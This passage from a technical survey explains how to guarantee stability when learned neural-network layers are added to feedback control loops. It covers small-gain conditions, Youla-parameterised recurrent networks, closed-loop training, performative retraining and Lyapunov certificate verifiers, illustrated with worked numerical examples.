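Substituting ‖x‖ ≤ γ(‖u‖ + ‖w‖) and ‖u‖ ≤ μ‖ŵ‖ shows that the signal returning to the layer is at most δ(γ + 1)μ times as large as the one that left it. The loop is stable if this factor is below 1:

μ < 1 / (δ(γ + 1)).

In the example, δ = 0.1 and γ = 10, so the condition guarantees stability for |m| below 0.91. That covers just under half of the range from −3 to 1. The condition looks very cautious against the range from −10 to 1, but that comparison is less fair because the condition uses only the size of the error.

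The limit loosens as the model improves. It rises to about 16 if the true factor is 0.81, and disappears if the model is exact. The ordinary small-gain limit for a layer that acts on the state stays at 1/γ however good the model is.

A recurrent equilibrium network with a prescribed gain bound can satisfy the condition for every weight vector, so training remains unconstrained. δ and γ are hard to find because they describe the real system, which the engineer knows only through the model and a finite number of tests. Furieri and colleagues also leave open how much performance the best controller loses through model error. Researchers have answered that question rigorously only for linear systems with quadratic costs.

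### When the layer cannot measure the whole state

Most machines have sensors for only part of their state, so engineers use an *observer*, a model that runs in parallel with the machine and estimates the full state from the measurements. The layer receives the difference between the measurement and the observer's prediction.

Barbara and colleagues find that a contracting layer with a finite Lipschitz bound gives a closed loop with the same two properties if the system is linear with partial measurements, or nonlinear with its full state measured. In both cases, every controller that achieves such a loop also has the Youla form. For nonlinear systems with partial measurements, a similar equivalence holds if the designer requires only finite gain. But the closed loop may not be contracting when nonlinear dynamics, partial measurements and unknown disturbances are all present.

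The cause is again that the layer's output affects its input. In a linear system, the observer's error evolves independently of the action, because the action moves the true state and the estimate by the same amount. In a nonlinear system, the rate at which the error grows or shrinks can depend on the state, which the layer's action affects.

Their counterexample has a single state variable. With its reference signal at zero, the system and its observer are

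x(t+1) = 0.5|x(t)| + u(t) + w(t),

x̂(t+1) = 0.5|x̂(t)| + u(t),

and the layer computes u = min(2.5 − 5(x − x̂), 0). Each component is contracting. Under a constant disturbance w = 2, however, two runs from different starts need not come together. Starting from x = 0 and x̂ = −1, the state settles at about −1.4. Starting from x = −1 and x̂ = 0, it ends up cycling through roughly 6.3, −0.9 and −9.3 forever.

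The observer in this example is poor because it never corrects its estimate, even though the sensor measures x perfectly. If the designer predicted each state from the last measurement, the problem would reduce to the fully measured case and contraction would still hold. The example disproves the general theorem, but it doesn't show that well-designed observers often cause trouble.

Even in this example the state stays bounded. The observer's error has a limit that depends on the disturbance and not on the layer's output, however strong the layer is. From this Barbara and colleagues derive a weaker guarantee, which they call *d-tube contraction*. For two runs with the same inputs,

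|χᵃ(t) − χᵇ(t)| ≤ καᵗ + c × (largest |d| so far), with α < 1,

where χ is the state of the whole loop, d collects the unknown disturbances and the measurement noise, κ depends on the starting states and c is a constant. The two runs end up within a distance proportional to the disturbance. If the disturbance is zero, they converge. The loop also responds smoothly to inputs that the observer receives, such as a reference signal, so it pays to measure or estimate disturbances and pass them on as known inputs.

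The designer can still make the loop fully contracting by limiting the layer's Lipschitz bound so that the remaining feedback passes the small-gain test.

### Experiments with the Youla-REN

Barbara and colleagues call a recurrent equilibrium network in this position a Youla-REN. Their experiments test whether the structure helps when ordinary training tends to produce unstable controllers.

In the first, the system is nonlinear, and the sensors measure two of its three state variables. The cost function is the size of the control action plus a penalty, weighted by 500, for exceeding a soft limit. It has no term for the state, so doing nothing minimises it, even though the system is unstable without control. The trained Youla-REN reduced the cost function well below the base controller's value, mostly by keeping the action within the soft limit, and the loop remained stable. Reinforcement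 learning usually needs extra reward terms to get this result. Because the system is nonlinear, partly measured and noisy, the theory guarantees only the d-tube property here.

The second experiment is the two-variable problem on which residual layers passed their 100-second training runs but diverged later. It is the cleanest comparison of the three because the Youla-REN used the same type of network and the same length of run, and only the layer's input differed. The Youla-REN converged smoothly to a cost close to the known optimum and stayed stable on long runs at every stage of training that the researchers checked. The residual layers never came near the optimum, and their results depended strongly on the learning rate.

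The third is the cart with a pole of uncertain mass. The model cannot be exact here, so the guarantee comes from the Lipschitz bound of 1.7 that Barbara and colleagues computed for the range of masses. They trained on batches of 64 randomly drawn masses and tested on runs eight times as long as those in training. The Youla-REN was stable over the whole range. Its control cost was very close to that of a fixed linear controller designed for the true mass, which the Youla-REN was not given. A linear controller designed for the nominal mass did worse, as did a version with a linear Q, whose control cost levelled off much higher. Barbara and colleagues suggest that the nonlinear layer learns to adapt to the mass.

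They also trained networks with no base controller or model. Some of the networks with memory eventually reached a similar cost, but they needed many more rounds of training, and the best of them was unstable on runs longer than those in training.

All three experiments are simulations of systems with at most four state variables. In the first two, the observer's equations match the simulated system exactly, so the results do not show how well the method works with a model identified from data. Barbara and colleagues say the main drawback of the approach is that it needs a good observer, and hence a good model.

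### Adding limits on inputs and outputs

Real actuators saturate, and many processes have outputs that must stay within limits. The theorem guarantees neither. Ravasio, Saccani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems*, add both kinds of limit with a design in two layers. The base system is a process modelled by a recurrent network, and its input is the sum of a stabilising part and a learned part:

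u = ū + K(x − x̄) + clip(M(ŵ)).

Here x̄ is the target state, ū is the constant input that holds the process there, K is a fixed matrix, and M is a recurrent equilibrium network that acts on the disturbance estimate. The clip keeps each component of the learned part within a limit the designer chooses.

Ravasio and colleagues design K first. They use matrix inequalities to look for a K and an ellipsoid around the target such that a state in the ellipsoid stays there for every disturbance up to a known size and every learned action within the clip. The inequalities also ensure that all inputs and outputs are within their limits while the state is in the ellipsoid. With such a K, the limits hold whatever M does, provided the process starts inside the ellipsoid.

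This clip does not create new resting points, unlike the cap on u = 0.3x in the room. The layer acts on the disturbance estimate, so its input and output die out when the disturbance does, and clipping can only make the output smaller. The stabilising part then returns the state to the target. Ravasio and colleagues also prove a converse, that their structure can reproduce every stable closed loop that keeps the state in the ellipsoid and the learned part within the clip.

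The converse is narrower than the one for unconstrained systems because it applies only to a particular ellipsoid and clip. A wider clip gives the learned part more room to improve performance, but K must then withstand larger actions, and the ellipsoid may shrink until it is too small to be useful. For large disturbances or a wide clip, the inequalities may have no solution.

The method assumes that the layer receives the full state, which is a strong assumption when the state belongs to a recurrent network and has no physical meaning. Ravasio and colleagues design an observer for such models in their earlier work on regional stability. The main inequality for that observer has a solution if and only if any part of the linearised model that cannot be inferred from the sensor readings decays on its own.

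The researchers tested the two-layer scheme on a simulated pH-neutralisation process, a standard benchmark in which a controller adjusts a flow of alkaline liquid to hold the outflow at a set pH. The flow had to stay between 12.5 and 17 units and the pH between 5.94 and 9.13. They fitted a recurrent model with 10 state variables and five tanh activations to simulated data sampled every 15 seconds, and limited the learned part to about 0.09 in normalised units.

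The objective in this test penalises errors in hydrogen ion concentration instead of errors in pH. Because pH is logarithmic, it penalises an acidic error more than an alkaline error of the same size in pH, which reflects the greater environmental harm of acid. This also makes the objective non-convex and hard for conventional methods to handle. Engineers usually replace it with a squared pH error, which treats both directions alike.

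Training with the concentration cost made the process approach the set point from the alkaline side, as intended. Over 20 runs, acidic deviations were on average 7.9% smaller than with the same scheme trained on an ordinary tracking error, and the input stayed within its limits. The improvement is modest, as expected with such a tight clip. The proof covers the fitted recurrent model, so it applies to the process itself only if the two differ by no more than the disturbance the design allows for.

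## Training the layer inside the feedback loop

A layer that cannot destabilise the loop must still be trained to do something useful, and for most other designs training also determines whether the loop is stable. The obvious training method, fitting the layer to records of the base system's past operation, can fail however good the fit is, because connecting the layer changes the system that produced the records.

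### Why a good fit to recorded data can fail

Suppose a constant disturbance w acts on the room, such as heat from a machine that someone left running:

x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + u(t) + w.

Without a layer, the gap x settles at 5w. Engineers measure w separately, record the settled gap for many values of w, and fit a layer that uses x to compute the correction needed to cancel the disturbance. The formula u = −0.2x fits the records perfectly because every recorded gap is 5w.

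Once connected, the layer cancels only half the disturbance. The loop becomes x(t+1) = 0.6x(t) + w and settles at 2.5w, where the layer's output is −0.5w. The formula is correct only when the gap is five times the disturbance, and the layer's correction changes that ratio. Training on more records of the same kind would not help, because the error on them is already zero.

Machine learning researchers call a difference between training data and the data a model meets in use *distribution shift*. A layer can also cause it by moving the system into states that the records hardly cover, where a network's output may be badly wrong. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, proposes to treat the training data as a safe region and keep the system inside it. Avoiding rare states one step ahead is not enough, since a state may be common in the data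 and still lead only to rare ones. Kang's *Lyapunov density model* therefore looks further ahead. With P(x, u) for the density of the training data at state x and action u, it is a function G that satisfies

G(x, u) = max{ −log P(x, u), min over u′ of G(f(x, u), u′) }.

The program computes G by starting from −log P, which is large where data are rare, and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until G stops changing. Each pass accounts for one more future step and raises G wherever even the best next action leads to a region where data are rarer. If a controller takes only actions with G(x, u) ≤ −log c, another such action is always available at the next state, so the system can stay where the density is at least c.

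On a simulated hopping robot, a low c let the controller exploit errors in its model until the robot fell over, and a high c made the robot stand still. G must also be learned from the same limited data, so it too suffers from distribution shift. The learned G still did better than one-step density limits on several tasks.

A limit on the states alone would not have caught the failure in the room. If the records cover a wide range of disturbances, they already contain every gap that occurs in the connected loop, and only the disturbance that causes each gap is different.

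### Training on simulated runs

The more direct remedy is to train the layer while it is connected to a simulation of the base system. The program runs the closed loop for T steps with the current weights, which is called a *rollout*, and adds up a cost g(x(t), u(t)) over those steps. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the total and starts again. The layer now learns from states that its own actions produced.

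The gradient has to account for those actions. For the room with u = −kx and no disturbance, let s(t) be the derivative of x(t) with respect to k. Differentiating x(t+1) = (0.8 − k)x(t) gives

s(t+1) = (0.8 − k)s(t) − x(t).

The term −x(t) is the immediate effect of a change in k. The term (0.8 − k)s(t) carries forward the effect of that change from earlier steps, which returns to the layer through the state. Training on fixed records omits the second term because recorded states do not change with k.

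In a larger system, the gradient passes through the model of the base system, the existing controller, and the layer's memory if it has one. Training changes only the layer's weights, so an existing neural controller stays frozen. The program must still differentiate through that controller because its output depends on states that the layer has influenced. Not every simulator can be differentiated. Barbara and colleagues describe the usual alternative, which is to perturb the actions or the weights at random and estimate the gradient from the resulting costs. *Actor-critic* methods add a second network, the critic, to the network that acts, the actor. The critic is trained to predict future cost, which makes the gradient estimate less noisy.

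Long rollouts are expensive, and in an unstable loop the derivatives grow along with the state. At k = −0.3, where the gap grows by a tenth per step, the derivative after 100 steps is more than a million times the starting gap. Engineers therefore have good reasons to keep rollouts short, but a short rollout can hide slow divergence. Consider a layer with one memory variable q, which starts at zero:

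u(t) = −0.485x(t) + q(t), q(t+1) = 0.99q(t) + 0.01035x(t).

The layer is stable by itself. If the room starts at 10, the layer reduces the sum of x(t)² over 100 steps from 278 to 119. But part of the state grows by 0.5% per step. The gap is 0.35 after 100 steps, which looks like convergence, and 31 after 1,000. The residual layers that Barbara and colleagues trained on 100-second runs diverged late in the same way. A longer test would reveal this divergence, but no finite test can rule out a slower one.

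### A stable result and a stable path

When engineers train in simulation and deploy only the finished layer, only the final weights have to keep the loop stable. A simulated run that diverges wastes some computing time. A layer that learns on the real machine needs the stronger guarantee that the loop stays stable at every step while the weights change.

Proving that the system is stable under each fixed setting of the weights does not prove that it stays stable while the weights change. The previous section gave two weight matrices, one with rows (0, 4) and (0, 0) and the other with rows (0, 0) and (4, 0). Each, used alone, sends every state to zero within two steps. If the weights alternate between them, starting with the second, the state (1, 0) goes to (0, 4), then to (16, 0), and keeps growing sixteenfold every two steps.

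A single Lyapunov function that decreases under every setting the layer might use proves that the system is stable, because the function then decreases at each step whichever setting applies.

### Learning inside a certified region of weights

A group at Colorado State University developed a method with the stronger guarantee. *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory* (Kretchmar, 2000) gives the full account, and *Robust reinforcement learning control with static and dynamic stability* (Kretchmar, Young and colleagues, 2001) is the journal version. The layer is a small network of tanh neurons, trained by an actor-critic algorithm, that adds a correction to a fixed controller. The critic is used only for training and is outside the control loop, so the stability test doesn't need to include it.

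The method alternates between testing and learning:

1. Check that the base system is stable with its existing controller, and start the network with small output weights so that it has little effect.
2. Give each weight Wᵢ a permitted range, from Wᵢ(1 − pᵢ) to Wᵢ(1 + pᵢ). Replace each tanh by a bound on its behaviour and each weight by an unknown number that may move within its range, and test whether the loop is stable for all of them. The test can use integral quadratic constraints.
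3. Multiply all the pᵢ by a common factor, and search for the largest factor that still passes the test.
4. Train with any learning algorithm. When an update would take a weight outside its range, reject the update and return to step 2 with the current weights at the centre.

In the room example, let the layer compute u = −a tanh(bx), with a and b positive. The gap shrinks at every step, from any starting point, as long as ab is below 1.8. If both weights start at 1, each can vary by up to 34% at the same time, because 1.34 × 1.34 is just under 1.8. V(x) = x² always falls within these ranges, so training can change the weights at every step.

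Suppose training takes a to 1.34 and b to 0.7. Their product is now 0.94, and a new test permits changes of about 38%, so a may rise to about 1.85. The first range covered only the changes the test could certify from the starting weights. The ranges shrink near the true limit, and at ab = 1.7 they allow changes of less than 3% in either direction.

Kretchmar stresses that the ranges seldom change what the layer learns. The weights follow the same path as in ordinary training unless that path nears the edge of the whole region the test can certify. The way the designer divides the permitted change among the weights therefore mainly affects the number of tests. In one small example with two weights that mattered for stability, training used five successive ranges.

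Kretchmar tried the method on several simulated systems. The table gives the squared tracking error (the accumulated difference between the output and its target) for three of them.

| System | Fixed controller alone | With the trained layer |
|---|---|---|
| First-order positioning | 33.20 | 11.73 |
| Mass, spring and damper | 246.6 | 76.3 |
| Distillation column | 0.286 | 0.243 |

The large improvements in the first two rows are weak evidence of the layer's value, since Kretchmar deliberately chose poor controllers to leave room for learning. In the positioning task, raising the controller's gain from 0.1 to 1 would have given optimal control without a network.

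The distillation column is a fairer test because its two inputs interact strongly and small inaccuracies in the model can ruin a controller. Kretchmar simulated a "real" column by making one input 20% stronger than in the model and the other 20% weaker. A controller designed to invert the model exactly had an error of 0.019 on the model and 0.646 on this column. A robust controller, designed to tolerate such inaccuracies, had an error of 0.286, and the layer reduced that by a further 15%. Training took 500,000 simulated seconds, almost six days, and Kretchmar reports having considerable difficulty getting the improvement because the outcome depended heavily on the learning parameters.

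The benefit of the stability test is clearest in the spring system, where Kretchmar trained the layer once with each of two versions of the test and once without it. All three runs ended with similar weights and performance, but without the test the layer passed through settings that drove the loop into a sustained oscillation. Unconstrained training on the distillation column also passed through unstable settings. On a real plant, such settings could cause damage before training produced a good controller.

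Kretchmar acknowledges a technical gap in the guarantee. The most common software for the test, called µ-analysis, assumed that the unknown parts of the loop were linear and did not change over time. A tanh neuron with changing weights violates both assumptions, so passing the test was only a good approximation to a proof. The version based on integral quadratic constraints allows parts that are nonlinear and change over time, but it requires a limit on how fast the weights change.

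Anderson, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Control Using Integral Quadratic Constraints for Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended the method to layers with memory. By then, the method's main weakness was the amount of computation its repeated tests took. Knight (2008), in *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks with Applications*, explains that a conservative test certifies smaller ranges of weights, so training reaches their edges sooner and more tests are needed. To reduce the number of tests, Knight added a term to each update that pushes the weights away from the edge.

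Knight's main example is a recurrent controller with three memory variables, attached to a simulated machine with two masses joined by springs. For one setting of the weights, the small-gain theorem required the controller's gain to be below 0.68, but the best available bound on that gain was 0.98. The full test still certified the loop, and then allowed individual weights to change by amounts between 0.1, a minimum that Knight imposed, and 1.85. These limits were tight largely because the test accounted for uncertainty about the machine; with the nominal model alone, some weights could change by twice as much.

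### What replaced the certified region

Later methods build the stability condition into training. In projected training, the program takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves the weights to the nearest setting that satisfies a convex stability inequality. Some parameterisations, such as recurrent equilibrium networks, are stable for all weights, so they need no stability test during training.

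These methods guarantee stability for each setting of the weights, provided the weights stay fixed. That is enough for training in simulation, where the program changes the weights between runs and each run starts afresh, but not for learning on a live machine, which the Colorado group wanted. A family of recurrent layers that contains every stable linear system also contains the two matrices above, and a learning algorithm that alternated between them would make the layer's memory grow without limit. The newer methods have therefore replaced the certified region for offline training, but a layer that adapts in operation also needs an argument about how its weights change.

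### Retraining on data that the layer has shaped

Many deployed layers keep their weights fixed for weeks and are then retrained on recent records. This creates a second, slower feedback loop, because the layer affects the records used to train its next version.

In the room, the first layer was u = −0.2x, and it left a gap of x = 2.5w. The correction that cancels the disturbance in the new records is therefore u = −w = −0.4x. In general, a layer u = −kx leaves a gap of w/(0.2 + k), so the correction −w equals −(0.2 + k)x. Every version fits its records perfectly, but each retraining adds 0.2 to k. The gap shrinks to 0.56w by the eighth version, with k = 1.6, but under the ninth, with k = 1.8, the room oscillates without settling.

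Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a condition under which repeated retraining settles down. Let D(θ) be the distribution of the data when the deployed layer has weights θ. Retraining picks the weights that minimise the average loss ℓ on those data:

θₙ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) for z drawn from D(θₙ).

The condition involves three constants:

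- ε limits how strongly the data respond. If the deployed weights change by an amount h, the distribution moves by at most εh, measured by how far the data points would have to travel on average.
- β limits how strongly the loss responds to the data. If a data point moves by h, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights changes by at most βh.
- γ, which here measures curvature and not gain, is the least rate at which that gradient grows as the weights move away from the minimum.

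Retraining converges to a single resting point, from any start, if

εβ/γ < 1.

The proof compares the results of retraining before and after the deployed weights change by h. Retraining on the original data gives weights at which the average gradient is zero. On the shifted data, the average gradient at those weights is at most βεh. Since the gradient grows at a rate of at least γ with distance from the minimum, the new minimum lies within βεh/γ of the old one. Each round therefore multiplies the difference between successive versions by at most εβ/γ. This resembles the small-gain theorem, with ε as the gain from weights to data and β/γ as the gain from data to weights.

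For a worked case, let the layer have a single weight θ, a threshold that engineers reset to the mean of recent readings. Suppose the deployed threshold shifts that mean to 10 + eθ, perhaps because people adjust their behaviour to it. With the loss (z − θ)²/2, both β and γ equal 1, and ε is the size of e. Retraining gives

θₙ₊₁ = 10 + eθₙ.

If e is not 1, the resting point is 10/(1 − e), and each round multiplies the threshold's distance from it by e. Retraining therefore converges from any starting threshold exactly when e is between −1 and 1. With e = 0.5, the threshold goes from 0 to 10, 15 and 17.5, and approaches 20. With e = −1.5, it goes from 0 to 10, −5, 17.5 and −16.25, moving farther from the resting point of 4 each round. With e = 1, it rises by 10 each round and has no resting point.

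Like the small-gain theorem, the condition does not depend on the sign of the response. When e is below −1, retraining overshoots, and smaller changes prevent this. If engineers move the threshold only a fraction r of the way to the new mean, the multiplier becomes 1 − r(1 − e). For e = −1.5, any r between 0 and 0.8 gives convergence. Pooling the data from all past deployments in equal parts has a similar effect. For the same e, the thresholds are then 10, 2.5, 3.75 and 3.91, and they approach 4. When e is 1 or more, smaller changes in the same direction only delay the divergence.

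The theorem also assumes that the data depend only on the currently deployed version. If people or machines take time to respond to a new version, engineers have to wait for the data to settle before they retrain. The weights that retraining settles on also need not be the best choice. They are the best fit to the data they produce, but other weights might produce data that are easier to fit.

The retrained room layer corresponds to e = 1, since each round takes k to k + 0.2. If the layer instead uses the disturbance estimate ŵ from the previous section and the model is exact, then e = 0, because ŵ equals w whatever the layer does. The first round of training gives u = −ŵ, and so does every later round.

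If the model uses a factor of 0.8 while the room's true factor is 0.9, the layer's actions affect its input again. For a layer u = mŵ, the settled estimate is 2w/(1 − m), and retraining replaces m by (m − 1)/2. This corresponds to e = 0.5. Starting from m = 0, retraining gives −0.5, −0.75 and −0.875, approaching −1, where the gap is zero. All of these values lie between −10 and 1, the range of m in which the room is stable with this model error.

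## Checking a trained layer with Lyapunov certificates

The guarantees described so far depend on how engineers built or trained the layer. Often, though, engineers have a layer from ordinary training, with no gain limit or special structure, and want to know whether the loop is stable. Lyapunov's direct method applies to such a layer too, but they must find a function V that decreases and prove that it decreases at infinitely many states.

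### From an inequality to a region

Suppose training has given the room the layer u = 0.5x³, so that the loop is

x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + 0.5x(t)³.

A candidate Lyapunov function is V(x) = x². Each step multiplies the state by 0.8 + 0.5x², so away from the target V falls exactly when that factor is below 1, which means x² < 0.4, or |x| < 0.632. Every start in that interval leads back to the target, so the interval is a certified region of attraction. Here it is the whole region, because a state at the edge stays where it is and a state outside moves farther away. From 0.7, for example, the state moves to 0.73 and keeps growing.

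In general, the certified region is a level set, the states with V(x) ≤ c, that lies wholly inside the set where V falls. With more variables or a less convenient V, this region is smaller than the set where V falls. Suppose V = x² falls for every x between −1 and 0.6. A state at −0.9 may jump to 0.8, where V is lower but may then grow. The proof therefore covers only starting states with |x| < 0.6.

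An unstable system can appear stable if no one checks that some sublevel set of the Lyapunov function V (the points where V is at most some constant) fits inside the region that the program checked. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* gives the example x(t+1) = 2x(t), which moves away from zero unless it starts there. Yet V(x) = (x² − 4)²/5 is never negative, and it falls at every step that starts within 0.5 of zero, except at zero itself. It falls because V has a peak at zero and the state is moving away from it. Every sublevel set of this V includes the points 2 and −2, so none fits inside the checked region.

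### The counterexample loop

Engineers used to pick V from a small family such as quadratic functions, whose level sets are ellipsoids and may fit the true region of attraction badly. *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) instead defines V(x) = |φ(x)|², where φ is a neural network built so that its output is zero only at the target. This makes V positive everywhere else, whatever the weights. Training starts from a small certified level set, simulates the system from states just outside it, and reshapes V so that the level set grows to include the states that return to it. V can be checked by testing a finite set of states and requiring V to fall at each one by more than L times the distance to the farthest state it represents, where L is a Lipschitz bound on the change in V.

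A year later, Chang, Roohi and Gao handed the check to a solver that covers all states in a region at once and looks for one that refutes V. Other researchers soon applied the same approach to systems with unknown equations and to functions that certify safety as well as stability. It works as a loop:

1. Train V to be positive and to fall at every state in a training set.
2. Have a verifier search the whole region for a state where V is not positive or does not fall.
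3. If the verifier finds one, add it to the training set and return to step 1.
4. If the verifier proves that none exists, find the largest level set of V inside the region.

A system with two state variables shows how the loop closes in on an answer:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + q(t), q(t+1) = 0.5q(t).

Let V = x² + pq², where p is the only number to train. With p = 1, the verifier finds that V rises from 1 to 1.25 starting at x = 0, q = 1. V falls from that state if p is above 4/3, so training sets p = 1.5. The verifier then finds that V rises from 17.5 to about 19.4 starting at x = 2, q = 3. Preventing this requires p above 16/9, so training sets p = 2. The change in V is then −0.75x² + xq − 0.5q², which is negative at every state except the target. The verifier finds no counterexample, and the proof is complete after three rounds.

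In *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022) run the loop with a neural V while also training a controller, starting from a linear controller. Training can then remove a counterexample by changing the controller as well as V, whereas only V can change if the layer is already fixed.

The loop may also run forever, either because the system is unstable and so has no Lyapunov function, or because the system is stable but training never finds a suitable V. Zhou and colleagues prove that for an asymptotically stable system, some network satisfies the conditions on almost all of the region of attraction, apart from a small neighbourhood of the target. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find this network, so a failed search is not evidence of instability.

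### Four kinds of verifier

Deciding whether a loop with even a single neuron is asymptotically stable is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. Each verifier therefore gives up some speed, generality or completeness.

**Satisfiability solvers** take a logical formula and either find values that make it true or prove that there are none. Zhou and colleagues use dReal, a solver for formulas with nonlinear functions of real numbers. Their formula is true wherever V violates the Lyapunov conditions in the region, excluding a small ball around the target. If dReal proves that the formula has no solution, V meets the conditions everywhere in the region outside the ball. Because dReal works to a limited precision, it checks a slightly loosened version of the formula. A counterexample it reports may therefore be false, but a proof that none exists is still valid.

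The formula has to include V, the controller and the equations of the machine. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, V had six hidden neurons and the learned model of the machine had 100 to 200. They tested textbook systems, such as an oscillator and an inverted pendulum with two state variables, and left the extension to high-dimensional systems for future work.

**Branch-and-bound** divides the region into boxes and computes a guaranteed upper limit on the change in V over each. If the limit is negative, the box is finished. If not, the program splits the box and tries again. In the room with the cubic layer, take an interval from a to b, both positive. The simplest limit combines the largest possible next state with the smallest present one:

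change in V ≤ (0.8b + 0.5b³)² − a².

From 0.1 to 0.6, this limit is about +0.34, which neither proves nor disproves that V falls throughout the interval. Repeated halving proves that it does with 22 intervals, the narrowest of which are next to 0.6 and only 0.008 wide. Near the target at zero, an interval can be no wider than a fifth of its distance from zero, so no finite number of intervals can reach zero. This is one reason why verifiers leave out a small ball around the target. Higher dimensions are also difficult because a grid with 22 pieces along each of six axes has more than 100 million boxes, although a program needs small boxes only where V barely falls.

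Tighter limits reduce the number of boxes a program has to check. For networks, a method called CROWN encloses each activation function between two straight lines and carries these limits through the layers. A program can also split on a ReLU neuron instead of a region of states, treating positive and negative inputs separately because the neuron is linear in each case. Mixed-integer programming does this with one yes-or-no variable per neuron. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2021 method by Dai and co-workers that finds both a controller and a Lyapunov function this way, after replacing every nonlinear part of the loop with a piecewise linear one.

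**Sum-of-squares programming** looks for an algebraic identity in place of a search over states. For the room, the drop in V is

x² − (0.8x + 0.5x³)² = (0.4 − x²)(0.9x² + 0.25x⁴).

The second factor is a sum of squares, so it is never negative, and it is zero only at the target. The drop is therefore positive whenever x² < 0.4 and x is not zero. This identity proves the result on the whole interval, up to its edge and down to the target, where branch-and-bound never finishes. A computer finds such identities by convex optimisation, because a polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when a positive semidefinite matrix represents it.

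The method requires the base system to be polynomial and the network to be described by polynomial equations and inequalities. A ReLU network can be described this way exactly. If a neuron's input is v, its output y is the only number that satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ v and y(y − v) = 0. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification* adds polynomial descriptions of functions that closely resemble tanh and softplus (a smooth version of ReLU), and extends the method to recurrent equilibrium networks.

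The obstacle is the size of the problem, because every neuron adds two variables, one for the present step and one for the next. The pendulum that Yin and colleagues certified has two state variables, and its network has 64 neurons and one output. Counting each of these at both steps gives 134 variables. A general sum of squares of degree four in 134 variables needs a matrix with 9,180 rows.

**Reachability analysis** computes every state that the loop can reach from a set of starting states. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) does this exactly for loops of ReLU networks with memory. It describes each set with both continuous and binary variables, so a set can have several flat-sided pieces. Each neuron whose input could have either sign adds one binary variable, four continuous ones and three equations. The number of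 such neurons grows with the size of the network, the size of the starting set and the number of steps.

The main example has two carts joined by springs and dampers, with four state variables. A recurrent network with four memory units represents the carts, and another with eight represents the controller. By the fifth time step, nine neurons could have either sign, which allows up to 512 combinations. To reduce computation, an engineer can cap the number of binary variables. The program then keeps the exact description for the neurons where an approximation would lose the most precision, and encloses the others in triangles. The resulting sets are too large but never too small, so a proof that they avoid a dangerous region remains valid.

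Zhang and Xu also run the method backwards from a small unsafe region to compute every starting state that reaches it at the fifth step. When a layer fails a check, an engineer can use this set to find the starting states responsible.

Reachability analysis covers only a fixed number of steps, so it can't prove stability on its own, but it can extend a stability proof. Suppose a verifier has certified the cubic room only for |x| ≤ 0.5. Every trajectory that starts with |x| ≤ 0.6 is inside that interval after five steps, so it also converges.

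A layer with memory enlarges the problem for all these verifiers because its memory is part of the loop's state. Adding a recurrent layer with 50 memory variables to a machine with two state variables gives a problem with 52, and V has to fall in all of them. Zhang and Xu start every memory at zero, so their sets describe only a freshly started layer.

### Certificates learned from samples

For many machines, the engineer has only a physics simulator and no equations to give to a solver. The engineer can still train V on simulated trajectories, but the resulting guarantee is probabilistic. In *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020) train V to decrease, with some margin, along n trajectories from random starts. They then bound the probability that V does not decrease somewhere along a new trajectory from the same distribution of starts. Up to logarithmic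 factors, the bound shrinks like k/n, where k is the effective number of parameters in V.

The paper's largest example is a simulated four-legged robot that an ordinary hand-tuned controller returns to standing after a random push. The Lyapunov function V was trained on up to 50,000 trajectories and tested on another 10,000. A trajectory counted as a failure if V did not decrease as required at one or more of 199 steps. The test results gave an upper limit on the failure rate that holds with 99% confidence. With 50,000 training trajectories, the median limit over 30 repetitions was 1.11%. It was 1.99% when a tenth of the training data was held back for testing in place of the separate test set.

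A failure here means that V did not decrease, though the robot may still have recovered. More seriously, the figure no longer holds if the distribution shifts, for example if pushes are harder in deployment than in training.

Most of the data goes into finding the Lyapunov function V. When the system has many variables, training a V that fails on fewer than 1% of trajectories takes tens of thousands of trajectories. Once V is finished, 459 fresh trajectories without a failure are enough to show with 99% confidence that it meets that limit.

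Boffi and colleagues also show that, under further assumptions, a learned V decreases at every state except those in a ball around the target and those near the edge of the sampled region. The number of trajectories needed to shrink that ball to radius r grows like 1/r²ᵖ, where p is the number of state variables. Halving the radius takes 16 times as many trajectories with two variables and 4,096 times as many with six. The theorem also assumes that trajectories from nearby starts stay close together, which is a stronger property than the stability V is meant to establish. The theorem is therefore useful for judging how good a learned V is, but not for finding out whether an unknown system is stable.

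### Certificates fitted to a recording

A weaker claim is that V fits a set of recorded trajectories. *The First Open-Source Framework for Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (Shen, 2025) uses the altitude history of a Scandinavian Airlines flight that suddenly lost height over Greenland in March 2024. V is a quadratic function of the altitude error and its rate of change, and the condition is that V never rises faster than a constant ε. After training, the program sets ε to the smallest value that makes the condition true at every sample.

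Such an ε exists for any finite recording, even one of a system that is running away. For example, when the runaway room with the layer u = 0.3x starts at x = 1, V = x² satisfies the condition over 25 steps with ε = 20.4. The condition also lacks the essential term in input-to-state stability that forces V down whenever the state is far from the target, so with only a constant ε, V may rise forever.

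Shen's program found one certificate for normal flight and another for the period up to the onset of the incident. Training diverged on the incident itself, though, as Shen notes, this does not prove instability. A sudden failure to fit could perhaps serve as an alarm, but a successful fit describes only past flight and does not guarantee stability over the next minute.

### From the model to the machine

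A verifier checks the equations that model a system, but the real system may behave differently. Suppose the room's heater is 80% stronger than the model assumes, so that the true loop is x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + 0.9x(t)³. The proof for |x| < 0.63 is still correct for the model, but it doesn't apply to the real room. Starting from 0.6, which is inside the certified interval, x goes to 0.67, 0.82 and 1.14 and keeps growing.

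Zhang and Xu's exact sets have the same limitation. They are exact for a network trained to imitate the carts, so a claim about the carts themselves would need a bound on the network's error.

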